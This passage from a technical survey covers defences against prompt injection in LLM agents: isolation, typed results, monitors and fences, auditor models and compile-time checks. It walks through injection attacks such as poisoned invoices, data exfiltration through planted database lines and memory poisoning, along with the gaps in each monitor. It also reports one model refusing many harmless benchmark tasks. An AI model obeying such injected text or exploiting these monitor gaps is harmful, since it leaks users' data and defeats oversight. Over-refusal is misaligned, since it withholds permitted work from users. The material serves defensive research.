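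Keeping the documents apart is useful in itself. In CV screening, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list among the uses of map-reduce, a poisoned CV can't lower a rival's score if no model reads both.

The reduce stage needs as much care as the map stage because it combines all the answers. It can run without a model, using an operation that tolerates a few corrupted inputs, such as a median. One corrupted score can shift the median of nine scores no further than a neighbouring score, whereas it can shift an average by any amount. The reduce stage can also be a model with tools, if software first checks the form of every answer, for example that it is a number.

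Context minimisation removes text from the model's context once it is no longer needed. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and includes a hidden instruction to offer a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database query. Software then deletes the request, and the model writes its reply from the query's results alone. This gives some protection against the user's own prompt, which most of the other patterns treat as trusted. It works only if the query is narrow, because an instruction could survive in free-text search terms.

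### How much fits in a result

Suppose one call has to report which supplier an invoice came from. It could return a short summary in prose, or it could choose from a list of 16 approved payees. If a result can take *n* different values, an attacker who controls it completely can convey at most log₂ *n* bits, a bound that Garby and colleagues also use. For the list, that is

log₂ 16 = 4 bits

A summary of 100 tokens, from a model with a vocabulary of 100,000, has room for

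100 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 1,661 bits

Other kinds of result fall in between:

| Result | Possible values | Most an attacker can convey |
|---|---|---|
| Match or no match | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of 16 approved payees | 16 | 4 bits |
| A date in the past year | 365 | 8.5 bits |
| An amount up to $2,000, in cents | 200,001 | 17.6 bits |
| A summary of 100 tokens | 100,000¹⁰⁰ | 1,661 bits |

An attacker could use the summary to tell the next model that the supplier has changed banks and give it a new account number. With the list, the attacker can only pick one of the 16 names the company wrote.

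The number of bits in an answer measures how much room an attacker has to give the next model new orders, but the damage depends on what the software does with each value. A one-bit answer can release a $2,000 payment, as the answer about the 15% note did. With only 16 possible values, a designer can check each one and work out the worst case. If the payment tool has a ceiling of $2,000 and pays only these suppliers, a wrong choice sends at most $2,000 to a firm the company already knows.

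Small allowances also add up. If each invoice allows 4 bits, an attacker who controls thirty invoices gets 120 bits, which could matter if a model later reads the thirty choices as one list.

### Results that cannot hold an instruction

Willison's Dual LLM pattern already let the planner read an answer from a checked list. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) generalizes that exception. Its quarantined model may send the planner integers, floating-point numbers, true-or-false answers and items from a list that the designer has vetted. It can combine several of these in one structured result, which the paper calls a handoff. Free text stays in variables that the planner cannot read. Dates are not among the permitted types, but the paper's calendar agent chooses from a fixed list of time slots instead.

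Integers need more care than this rule provides. Jacob and colleagues reason that a number cannot represent an instruction, but computers store text as numbers, so a long integer could encode an instruction that a capable model might be able to decode. They cap the length of lists to prevent decoding attacks, but their general rule doesn't limit the range of a single integer. Designers should set a range, as Jacob and colleagues did for their shopping agent.

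They built that shopping agent for WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. Anyone can write a review, so a review can carry an injection. The quarantined model reads each review separately and scores it from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and, separately, on how relevant it is. The planner receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. This is map-reduce with a median as the reduce step. One hostile review has little effect on the median, but a seller who posts fifty false ones could still raise it.

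The calendar agent arranges meetings by email. Its quarantined model turns the other person's messages into a list of suggested time slots, and the planner compares those slots with the user's calendar.

A bug report is much harder to reduce to a few typed values. The third agent repairs software. Its handoff contains a category from a list of about fifty, an estimate of the repair's size, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. Another model reads the handoff and a clean copy of the code, then writes three possible repair plans. A quarantined judge, which is allowed to read the original report, returns only the number of the best plan. The planner then works from the handoff and that plan.

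| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, typed results | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, typed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros were almost guaranteed, because each test used one fixed injection, such as an order to create a file called `pipipi.py`, that the planner had no way to receive. Jacob and colleagues exclude attacks that mislead with false information, and those remain possible. An attacker could use a bug report to direct the planner to the login code and have "improper permissions" chosen from the list of categories. It is unclear what the planner would do then.

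The columns on completed tasks are more informative. Typed results did not reduce task completion in shopping and scheduling, where the useful content of a message is a score or a time. In bug fixing, completion fell by 23 points, even after considerable testing to find a good handoff. Jacob and colleagues attribute this drop to the importance of ordinary language in real bug reports.

### Small messages in AI alignment

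AI alignment researchers had a version of this idea before anyone built agents from language models. In 2016, Paul Christiano described a problem he called security amplification. Given a model that behaves well on most inputs and badly on a few, the problem is to use copies of it to build a larger system for which bad inputs are much harder to find. One approach is to divide the input among the copies so that each sees only a small piece. If an attack needs a full page of text, no single copy then sees all of it.

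Low-bandwidth oversight applies the same limit to whoever supervises an AI system. An overseer who reads only *n* bits at a time can receive only 2ⁿ different messages. If *n* is 4, a tester can try all 16 in advance and see whether any leads to a bad decision. There are too many possible pages of prose to test this way, and one of them might persuade the overseer of something absurd.

Both proposals work only if hard problems can be divided into small pieces, and some may not be divisible. For example, settling a dispute with a supplier over a part shipment might depend on a phrase in one email, a delivery date in another and a discount in the order. A model that sees only one of these can't tell from it alone that it matters, and a designer can't list in advance every fact that might matter. The bug-fixing result is evidence of this loss, but it doesn't show how much is permanent. A better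 handoff or a better model might recover some of it. GPT-5.2 achieved 45.0% from file numbers and categories. This is close to the 48.0% that Jacob and colleagues cite for Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early 2025 model, reading the full reports on the larger benchmark from which they took their tasks.

### Building the clean context

Most agent software keeps one growing sequence across calls, so developers have to build the separation between them. Jacob and colleagues describe IsolateGPT as having a "hub-and-spoke architecture" in which each query to a language model runs in its own isolated execution environment. They group it with the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL as designs that return no content from the quarantined side to the planner.

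*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentSandbox, a framework that separates agents by how long they last. A persistent agent stores the user's profile and preferences and never deals with outside services. For each task, the framework creates an ephemeral agent, a new model instance that does the outside work and disappears when the task ends. If an injection hijacks the ephemeral agent, the hijack lasts no longer than the task.

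Three components control what the ephemeral agent receives and sends. A data minimiser decides which personal details it receives. An input/output firewall checks everything it exchanges with outside services, and a response filter checks its answer before the persistent agent reads it. In one example, a user asks for a trip to Paris, and a compromised flight-search tool returns an instruction to pay an attacker $500. The firewall converts the tool's reply into a fixed structure, which is meant to exclude such instructions.

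The data minimiser limits what goes into a call, which typed results do not. For the invoice assistant, it would give the ephemeral agent one order and one supplier's record, so even a fully hijacked agent could not reveal any others. However, AgentSandbox automatically adjusts the minimiser and the response filter by rewriting their prompts based on how earlier tasks turned out. Only the firewall has fixed rules. A prose answer that gets past the filter reaches the agent that holds the user's whole profile, so this connection is weaker than one that accepts only a number or a listed item.

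Garby and colleagues wrote the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents with two commands for isolating work. `fork` saves a copy of the current conversation with the model, runs a piece of work and then restores the copy, so nothing from the work stays in the conversation. `clear` empties the conversation. In one of their examples, a program explains the format of British postcodes once and then uses a fork for each of three addresses. Each fork contains the explanation but not the other addresses. To process an invoice, a program would fork and then clear, so that the model starts with only the invoice and the main conversation never contains it.

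Each value and each conversation in the language has a label that can mark it as untrusted, secret or both. Once an untrusted email enters a conversation, everything the model returns from that conversation counts as untrusted, including any code it writes.

Garby and colleagues prove that these labels can be relied on. Take two runs of the same program that differ only in the text of an untrusted email. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so each run has a range of possible outcomes, each with its own probability. If no run ever gets stuck, the theorem guarantees that the parts of the outcome labelled trusted have exactly the same probabilities in both cases. If some runs don't finish, the difference is limited:

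Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

Here d₁ and d₂ are the chances that each run fails to finish, including runs that a policy stops, and Δ is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. If an honest email causes 2% of runs to stop and a malicious one 6%, the trusted results can differ by at most 4 percentage points. An attacker can still stop the assistant from working, and whether the assistant stopped reveals a little information.

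The theorem covers every program in the language, including programs in which the model writes new code and runs it, and it doesn't assume that the model behaves well. Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs, has verified it, and the verification also covers the interpreter that calls the model. CaMeL has no comparable proof.

A useful agent sometimes has to act on an untrusted value, so the language also has an `endorse` command, which relabels a value as trusted. For example, a program might check that an email's category is on a fixed list, endorse it, and then use it as the subject of a reply. A second theorem guarantees that endorsing a value cannot expose a secret. Neither theorem guarantees that the value deserved to be trusted, so the program relies on a choice from a list carrying only a few bits of information.

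Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in this language, tests each program on an artificial bank account before running it on the real one, so error messages from untrusted data never feed back into the planning. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75.0% of ordinary tasks, while CaMeL completed 66.7% without its policies and 37.5% with them. These estimates have margins of error of about 20 points or more either way. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Randori's planner may write endorsements into its own programs. Garby and colleagues also tested two of the models without endorsements, and found that endorsements raised utility by 12.5 and 10.4 points.

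### Protecting the reasoning itself

None of these designs changes what happens inside a single call. *Capability-Routed Guard* (Liu, Wu and Sakuma, 2026) aims to protect the reasoning inside a call against users who want harmful help. The paper tests its guard on five attacks that steer a model's reasoning, including the Chain-of-Thought Hijacking described in the first section.

The guard runs before a main model whose hidden reasoning the defender can't see. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in most of the tests, reads the user's prompt and writes down what the user is actually asking for, which facts bear on safety, and what context the main model needs. Role-play, invented policies and long worked examples may help the smaller model understand the request, but they don't automatically pass to the main model as instructions. The smaller model then gives the request a risk score from 0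 to 5.

The guard normally blocks a request with a high risk score. It passes on a low-risk request and lets the main model reason as usual. For a request in between, it limits the main model's reasoning, for instance to 1,024 tokens, which leaves less room for a long chain of thought to weaken a refusal. After the main model answers, another check compares the answer with the task the user was authorised to request. If the main model refuses a request that the guard considered harmless, a fallback model can answer it briefly.

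With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, the attacks succeeded at these rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

| Attack | No defence | Best of five other defences | Capability-Routed Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Thought Hijacking | 100% | 55% | 12% |
| Mousetrap | 78% | 1% | 0% |
| SEAL | 100% | 42% | 4% |
| AutoRAN | 57% | 8% | 2% |
| FicDetail | 97% | 3% | 0% |

No single rival was best against all five. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the share that went unanswered rose only from 11.4% to 12.0%. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the main model, however, it rose from 4.8% to 8.8%. Removing the final check raised the success rate of Chain-of-Thought Hijacking from 12% to 26%. Replacing the structured reading of the prompt with a simple filter raised the share of refused harmless requests to 28.4%.

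These results are good, but the guard offers a different kind of protection. Its first reader is a language model that sees the attacker's entire prompt and passes free text to the main model, so an attacker who fools that reader faces no hard limit on what gets through. In the first section's terms, the guard lowers p but doesn't change B. Liu and colleagues did test an attacker who knew the guard's prompts and routing rules. More of that attacker's requests got past the first stage, but the final check caught them and the overall success rate stayed the same. They say this falls short of security against every possible adaptive attack. The guard also treats the user as the attacker, so the tests don't show how it would handle a poisoned invoice from a third party.

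### When one agent's data becomes another's instruction

Isolated parts still have to exchange results, and an attack can spread through that exchange. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each running its own copy of CaMeL on GPT-5.2. An orchestrator took the user's request and assigned work to the other two. A database agent could query a table of job applicants, and a notification agent could send email and Slack messages. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack. The attacker had planted an instruction in the database to send the same data to an outside address.

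The database agent's planner wrote a query without seeing the table, so the planted line could not affect the query. The result went back to the orchestrator, where a quarantined model summarised it without the planner seeing it. The orchestrator's program then put the summary into a sentence telling the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treated that sentence as a request from its user, so its planner read all of it, including the attacker's line. That planner then wrote a program to send a Slack message to Julie and an email to the attacker.

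All three agents had worked as designed. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another. Protecting each agent separately does stop attacks that have to hijack a particular agent on the way. For example, an existing attack that uses public data to make a database agent open a private table failed in all five trials.

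They also argue that the weakness is general. Their claim is that a system of two or more agents, arranged in a hierarchy, cannot have control-flow integrity if any of its tools returns untrusted data, even when every agent has it individually. The proof considers an agent that has such a tool:

- If the agent has another agent below it, some request will make it call the tool and then write the lower agent an instruction that depends on the result.
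- If it has an agent above it, that agent can ask it for the tool's output and then send it a second instruction that depends on the first answer.

In both cases an agent's plan depends on untrusted text.

The proof assumes that agents can put any tool's result into any later instruction. This is true of agents that send each other ordinary sentences. If an agent accepts only 16 fixed messages, a designer can write out the plan that follows from each, and an attacker can only choose among those plans. The proof also shows only that at least one request will break the system, so most requests may be safe.

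Multi-CaMeL, their repair, splits each message between agents in two. In simplified form, the call to the notification agent changes like this:

```python
# Separate CaMeL agents: the summary becomes part of the instruction.
notification_agent(f"Send this summary to Julie via Slack: {summary}")

# Multi-CaMeL: the summary travels beside the instruction.
notification_agent(
    "Send the summary to Julie via Slack.",
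    variables={"summary": summary},
)
```

The receiving planner reads only the first part, even though its program can fetch the summary when it runs. The interpreter enforces the split by refusing any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so safety doesn't rely on the sending model following the rule. Provenance tags also travel with the variables, so a policy in one agent can act on data that another agent collected. The repair can still miss a dependency that arises from a branch that did not run, a flaw it inherits from CaMeL's interpreter.

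To measure all this, they built MultiAgentDojo. It divides the tools in each AgentDojo setting among two to four specialist agents and adds an orchestrator above them. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models:

| Model | Attacks succeeded: no CaMeL / separate / multi-CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed: no CaMeL / separate / multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% |
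| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0.0% | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0.0% | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% |

Separate CaMeL agents had already cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Multi-CaMeL cut it to 0.0%, stopping about nine more attacks in 4,745. The gain is small, but anyone who understands boundary laundering can deliberately exploit the weakness that Multi-CaMeL addresses.

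Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the additional loss of utility as modest. On MultiAgentDojo, multi-CaMeL's completion rate for ordinary tasks was about 9 points lower than that of separate CaMeL agents, averaged over the five models. On their other benchmark, which consists of multi-step professional tasks, the average drop was 3.2 points, but GPT-4.1's was 16. Claude Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks. Excluding those refusals, it completed 84.4% under either version of CaMeL.

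A system can complete a task without doing it well. In one published run, the user asked the system to look at two people's websites and send them feedback. Under multi-CaMeL, the orchestrator's planner wrote the feedback into its program before any agent had opened either site. It praised one site for its "clean design and user-friendly interface", but that page held little more than a name, an email address and the attacker's injection. Peters-Gill and colleagues count the task as completed.

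Joins can also fail without an attacker. In several runs, an agent could not find data for the machine or dates its parent requested, so it returned data for a close match. The parent's program was already written, so it continued with the wrong figures. An invoice assistant could similarly pay against last month's order unless its program checks the returned order number.

Multi-CaMeL covers messages that pass up and down a hierarchy but leaves shared storage for future work. Jacob and colleagues' calendar agent shows why storage matters. Its planner copies the other person's meeting description into the user's calendar as a sealed variable, without reading it. But the planner can also read the calendar, so unless a provenance tag stays with the entry, on the next run it will find the attacker's words among the user's own appointments.

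## Restricting tool calls after untrusted text has been read

The calendar agent is vulnerable because its planner reads a calendar that an outsider has written in. Many agents have no separate planner. The same model reads the invoice and chooses the payment, so a barrier can only go between that model and its tools. This barrier is a monitor, ordinary software that receives every tool call the model proposes and allows or refuses it.

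### What a monitor does

Brijesh Dongol of the University of Surrey, in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, describes a monitor as a state with two functions. One decides each request, and the other updates the state as the agent works. A monitor for the invoice assistant could be very short:

```python
class Fence:
    def __init__(self):
        self.tools = {"read_mailbox", "look_up_supplier",
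                      "make_payment", "send_email", "run_code"}

    def allows(self, tool, arguments):
        return tool in self.tools

    def after_untrusted_read(self):
        self.tools -= {"make_payment", "send_email", "run_code"}
```

When the assistant proposes a call, the monitor receives the tool's name and arguments. When the assistant asks to read an email, the monitor receives only the name of the source, so nothing in the email can affect its decision. After allowing the read, the monitor withdraws the three tools through which money or data could leave the company. A rule that withdraws tools like this is called a fence. Other monitors keep different state, such as the number of emails the assistant may still send or the exact payment a clerk has approved.

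The monitor has to run outside the model because a model that has read the attacker's text may already be following the attacker's instructions. Spotlighting, a common defence, marks untrusted text, for instance by re-encoding it, and tells the model not to obey anything marked. Dongol proves that no reversible marking can guarantee that this works, because for any way a model might react to the raw text, some possible model reacts the same way to the marked text. Spotlighting may still work well on a particular model, but only testing can show that.

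A monitor is also useless if the agent can bypass it, for example by using its own unmonitored browser to read and send anything. The monitor must update its state before the untrusted text reaches the model, and if the agent issues several calls at once, the monitor must process them one at a time.

### Which leaks count

Noninterference, a definition of security from 1982, requires that an attacker see the same thing in any two runs that differ only in their secret data.

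The invoice assistant fails this test even when it works as intended. It tells the supplier whether the invoice matches the order, which reveals information from the company's private records. Dongol gives the example of an assistant that sends a user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. The user wants this disclosure, but noninterference forbids it. The traditional solution is a policy listing what the program may release, but someone has to write a new policy for each task.

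A model can obey an injected instruction without making the agent insecure. For example, if a stranger's email orders a calendar assistant to send the calendar, the stranger learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

Relative security compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never follows injected instructions. The idea comes from research on speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions early based on a prediction. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks exploited this behavior. That research compares a speculative processor with one that runs every instruction in order.

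Take two possible values of a secret, s₁ and s₂. The pair leaks if the attacker can send some text that produces different observations in the two cases. An agent is relatively secure if

leaks(agent) ⊆ leaks(reference)

Any two secrets that an attacker can tell apart with an injection must then also be possible to tell apart using some input without one. Anything the agent remembers from earlier sessions also counts as secret.

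The calendar assistant passes because the attacker may send the reference agent a different text. Suppose the assistant also holds a password reset code, and an email says "also include the reset code". If the model includes the code, the agent is insecure, because no email could make the reference agent send it.

This freedom to choose a different text also makes the definition weaker than it looks. The rival from an earlier section sends the invoice assistant guessed totals and studies the replies. An invoice for $400 is enough to tell an order of $400 from one of $460, and the same method works for any other pair of totals. An injection that makes the assistant write the exact total in its reply therefore adds no new leak under this definition, even though it saves the rival thousands of guesses. Dongol discusses an abstract version of this case and gives a stricter definition, uniform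 relative security, in which the text sent to the reference agent can't depend on the secrets. The invoice assistant doesn't meet this stricter definition.

### The fence theorem

Dongol's fence theorem guarantees relative security, in the stricter uniform sense, for every plan that meets these conditions:

1. A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, and a trusted interpreter runs it, so the model can't skip or alter a step.
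2. The monitor withdraws every tool that an injection can call, no later than the first untrusted read.
3. Nothing gives those tools back.
4. Each injection is a single tool call.
5. The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. It may put any secret into the arguments of a call, but the moment at which it obeys can't depend on a secret or on the monitor's answers.
6. The attacker sees only the contents and order of the messages that get out. The theorem doesn't cover leaks through timing, visible refusals or the number of messages.
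7. The run ends. If it may go on indefinitely, the theorem also requires that the model doesn't obey injections for ever.

Condition 2, read strictly, also covers the two look-up tools that the short monitor above leaves available. An injected look-up sends nothing to the attacker, but a company that wants the full guarantee would have to withdraw those tools too.

The proof compares the two agents step by step. Before the model first reads untrusted text, it has no injection to follow. Afterward, the monitor silently refuses every injected call while the reference agent waits. All their other steps are identical, so the attacker observes the same messages from both. Isabelle, a proof checker like Lean, has verified the theorem and the verdicts on 25 example agents. Dongol produced the proofs with the help of Claude Code.

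Condition 4 excludes some attacks that a fence can't stop. Suppose the plan is to read an email and send its text back to the sender, so the email tool has to stay available. An injected program could put a secret in the variable that holds the text, and the plan's own call would then send the secret to the sender. A sandbox can prevent this by discarding everything the injected program writes.

An attack on GitHub's agent tools, reported in May 2025, shows both the benefit and the drawback of restricting tool calls. A user asks an agent to look at the open issues in a public repository, where an attacker has filed an issue telling the agent to collect private information about the user and publish it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code). If the monitor withdraws the pull-request tool when the agent reads its first issue, the information stays private, but the agent also can't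 open a pull request to fix any issue it reads.

### Where to put the fence

In some of Dongol's examples, the plan raises the fence itself by calling a lock. The position of that call decides what an injection can reach. If the invoice assistant's lock withdraws the email tool, the possibilities are:

| Fence | Order of steps | What an injected email can send out |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Lock, read invoice, look up supplier's account | Nothing |
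| Middle | Read invoice, lock, look up supplier's account | Notes from earlier days |
| Late | Read invoice, look up supplier's account, lock | Notes from earlier days and the supplier's account |

Locking the tools after the assistant reads the untrusted text but before it opens the supplier's account is unsafe. The model can obey the injection at any moment after reading it, including before the lock, and the assistant's memory already contains other suppliers' details. A monitor that withdraws the tools as part of the read gives the same protection as locking them before the read, and it doesn't rely on the planner to put the lock call in the right place.

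An assistant that handles one invoice after another eventually needs its tools back. If the monitor restores them at the clerk's next request, the previous supplier's email may still be in the model's context, and the model can then follow instructions in it. The monitor should restore the tools only when a new session begins with an empty context. With that change, the guarantee extends to agents that run indefinitely, as long as the model doesn't keep following injected instructions forever.

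An empty context isn't enough if the agent has long-term memory. In 2024 a security researcher showed that a web page could make ChatGPT store an instruction in its memory. Later conversations loaded the instruction, and each answer then displayed an image whose web address carried the user's messages to the attacker. Dongol's fix is to treat loading the memory as another untrusted read, which triggers the tool restrictions again. The invoice assistant would then lose its payment and email tools whenever it opened its own notes.

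### Paying and replying after reading

If the company blocked all payments and email, the invoice assistant could read invoices but not act on them. The company needs a way to allow legitimate tool calls.

A budget of one email per invoice doesn't help by itself, because the injected email can go out first, use up the budget and block the legitimate reply. Dongol finds that a budget is secure when the plan uses it up before reading anything untrusted, but here the plan has to read the invoice before it can reply.

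The clerk could approve the reply instead. Suppose the clerk reads "We have paid your invoice" and approves one use of the email tool. Before the plan sends the reply, the model follows a hidden line in the invoice and emails the supplier a list of other suppliers' prices. The monitor finds an approval for the email tool, allows the call and marks the approval as used. It then blocks the reply the clerk read because no approval is left.

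Approving the exact call closes this gap. The monitor stores the recipient and text that the clerk approved, refuses the email with the prices because it doesn't match, and then allows the reply. Dongol proves that this is secure against every injection that uses the email tool, provided the attacker can't observe timing and the model eventually stops following the injected instructions. An attacker who can time the messages may still learn something. If an injected email is identical to the approved one, it goes out a step early, which reveals that the secret it was meant to carry equals the approved text. This risk is very small for short replies to suppliers.

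The clerk must also base the approval on information the attacker can't write. If the clerk copies the amount from a summary by the hijacked model, the monitor will enforce the attacker's figure.

For payments, the monitor could enforce the limits on bank details and amounts described earlier, but a little information could still leak. An approved supplier could plant an instruction to pay it $1 if a rival's price is above $400, and otherwise to attempt a payment that the monitor will refuse. If the dollar arrives, the supplier learns that the rival's price is above $400. Dongol finds the same leak in an agent that may fetch only one approved web page.

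A better arrangement for the routine cases uses two sessions:

1. The assistant reads the invoice. The fence withdraws its other tools, and the model returns a supplier number, an order number and a total.
2. Ordinary software checks that these are numbers in the expected ranges and ends the session, which clears the model's context.
3. In a new session, the monitor returns the tools. The plan looks up the account, compares the totals, pays and replies.

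The fence doesn't hinder the assistant here, because the assistant needs no other tool while it reads. If the plan shows the email to the model again in the second session, that is a new untrusted read, and the fence must be applied again. The company's monitor and cleared context are in effect the quarantined model of the earlier sections, and they have the same weakness, which is that the model can still return three false numbers. The fence theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to injected calls.

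### What the guarantee leaves out

A monitor that refuses every tool call meets the definition of relative security. The reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the same abilities, so comparing the two agents shows no difference. Anyone who uses this definition has to measure completed tasks separately.

Relative security also covers only leaks. Suppose an injection makes the assistant send $2,000 to the attacker's account. The payment doesn't depend on the company's secrets, so the attacker learns nothing about them and the theft satisfies the definition. A fence would stop this payment because it blocks all payments, but a proof of relative security doesn't guarantee that. Overpaying the right supplier by 15% can satisfy the definition for the same reason.

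Dongol does not cover the ordinary agent loop described in the first section, because an agent that chooses each call after seeing the previous result has no fixed plan, and so there is no reference agent to compare it with. Dongol also leaves out systems of several agents, and tools whose answer depends on the call. For example, an attacker who runs a search engine could read a secret in the query and then choose what to send back.

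A designer has to check the whole set of tools together, because tools that are each secure in this sense on their own can be insecure in combination. An agent that summarises email is secure if it can only read the mailbox or only fetch web pages, but it leaks if it can do both. Removing a tool can also make a secure agent insecure. If the agent's plan already sends a report to the attacker through one tool, an injection that sends the same report through another tool leaks nothing new. If the first tool is removed, the injection does cause a new leak.

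### Rules for combinations and for single calls

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", a guideline from October 2025, does this with a short checklist. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three at once should have a person supervising it or some other reliable check on its actions. The invoice assistant has all three, but splitting its work into two sessions satisfies the rule, since the first only reads and the second handles only checked numbers. A designer can easily apply the rule before writing any code, but it is only a rule of thumb. An agent with no private data could still delete files on a stranger's instructions without breaking the rule.

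Fides checks each call as the agent makes it. It labels messages and tool results by how trustworthy and how confidential they are, and allows a consequential call only if the decision to make it was based on trusted input. Dongol points out that a fence is the crudest version of this rule, with one label for the whole context. Separate labels let an agent keep some text out of a decision, and so keep access to more of its tools. In the earlier comparison of computer-use agents, Fides had a far higher token overhead than CaMeL.

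Progent also checks calls as they happen, using rules about tool names and arguments. It could enforce the $2,000 ceiling and the list of bank details. Nikolaou and colleagues describe its rules as local, meaning that they apply to one call at a time. A local rule would let through ten injected payments of $2,000 each.

### An auditor that is also a model

Checking whether a tool call makes sense for the task is hard to do with fixed rules. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model for this. That model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the proposed call, and a record of earlier calls with a short summary of each result, but not the emails or web pages themselves.

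The auditor checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether the arguments match what the user asked for. If any check fails, the auditor sends the agent an explanation, and the agent gets one chance to propose a different call.

Ying and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the auditor. The results for the strongest of their seven attacks were:

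| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 57.7% | 45.1% |
| Spotlighting | 62.5% | 61.0% | 0.3% |
| AgentVisor | 85.0% | 63.8% | 0.7% |

Spotlighting stopped almost every attack here, even though it offers no guarantee against a worst-case model, but it caused the agent to fail more than a quarter of its ordinary tasks. AgentVisor caused no such loss, though it made the agent about 1.4 times slower when there was no attack. The results without an attack are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a sample of 40 tasks rather than AgentDojo's full 97, so small differences between them mean little.

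Under indirect attack, the agent completed 66.7% of its tasks when it could revise a call the auditor had rejected, compared with 13.3% when the auditor could only block calls. But the revised call runs without a second audit, so an agent that is still hijacked can make one unchecked call.

The auditor also reads arguments that the hijacked agent wrote, so an attacker might be able to influence it through them. Ying and colleagues tried injections that told the system to ignore its security check, and none succeeded. But they tested only handwritten attacks, not ones that a program had optimised against the auditor. For the invoice assistant, the auditor would probably detect a payment to a stranger. Checking whether $460 was the right amount would be much harder, because the auditor never sees the invoice.

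### Checking before anything runs

A monitor that blocks the last call in a plan can't undo the calls already made. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before the first tool call. It turns the program into a map of every order the steps could run in, and a standard verification tool searches that map for a path that breaks a rule. If the tool finds one, the planner receives a description of the path and tries to repair the program.

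These rules can cover the order of steps, which a check on one call at a time handles poorly. Suppose the company wants the assistant to look for an earlier payment before making a new one. The rule would be

AG(call_make_payment ⇒ check_previous_payment_called)

where A means "on every path" and G means "at every step". This comes close to fixing the double payment that the earlier CaMeL program allowed. But CaMeLoT ignores the conditions in `if` statements and treats both branches as possible. It can confirm that the program looks for an earlier payment, but not that the program stops when it finds one.

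Nikolaou and colleagues could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in this form. Most of the others depend on facts that emerge only during the run, such as who can read a shared file. They also ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT on the 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no injections. The program didn't do what the user wanted under either system in 22 tasks. The two systems agreed on whether to allow the program in 59 of the other 75. CaMeLoT therefore works best as an early filter, with CaMeL's own checks still running afterward.

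In a separate test, researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for an assistant that handles security alerts, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose most of the rules because CaMeL can't express them, so the result shows what CaMeLoT adds but is little evidence of how often real plans break such rules.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a compiler for a similar purpose. Whenever the agent needs to act, the model writes a piece of Scala code, and the compiler checks the whole piece before any of it runs. In one example, the code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program expects a number. The compiler rejects the code, so the balance stays at 100. An ordinary Python agent would have changed the balance before reaching the mistake.

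The same check can limit which tools the code uses. In LACUNA, a program can use a tool only if it holds a value called a capability, which stands for permission. A developer could give the step that reads invoices no capability for payments or email. A hijacked model could still write code that pays the attacker, but that code wouldn't compile. This has the same effect as a fence, except that the developer decides in advance which tools each step may have.

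A compiler can't check whether a permitted payment goes to the right supplier, since a wrong supplier number has the same type as a right one. The checks also seem to reduce utility somewhat. On 392 customer-service tasks with DeepSeek's V4 Flash model, LACUNA solved 76.0%, while an ordinary tool-calling agent solved 90.0%. Zhao and colleagues call this "on par", which is hard to accept for a gap of 14 points. On the retail tasks, the compiler rejected 22.4% of the code the model wrote, although the model could usually correct it.

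Scala also has features that let code escape these checks, such as the ability to start a separate program on the machine. Zhao and colleagues recommend a compiler setting that forbids those features. Even with that setting, code that passes every check can run forever or use up the machine's memory, so the environment it runs in has to limit its time and memory.

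## Running code and tools inside a sandbox

A monitor checks a tool call before it runs, but not what happens afterwards. If the invoice assistant asks to run a script, the monitor can inspect the script's text, but the script can then start other programs without making another tool call. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, gives this as the reason to set limits in the operating system. Attackers often reach a blocked tool through an allowed one, but operating-system limits apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

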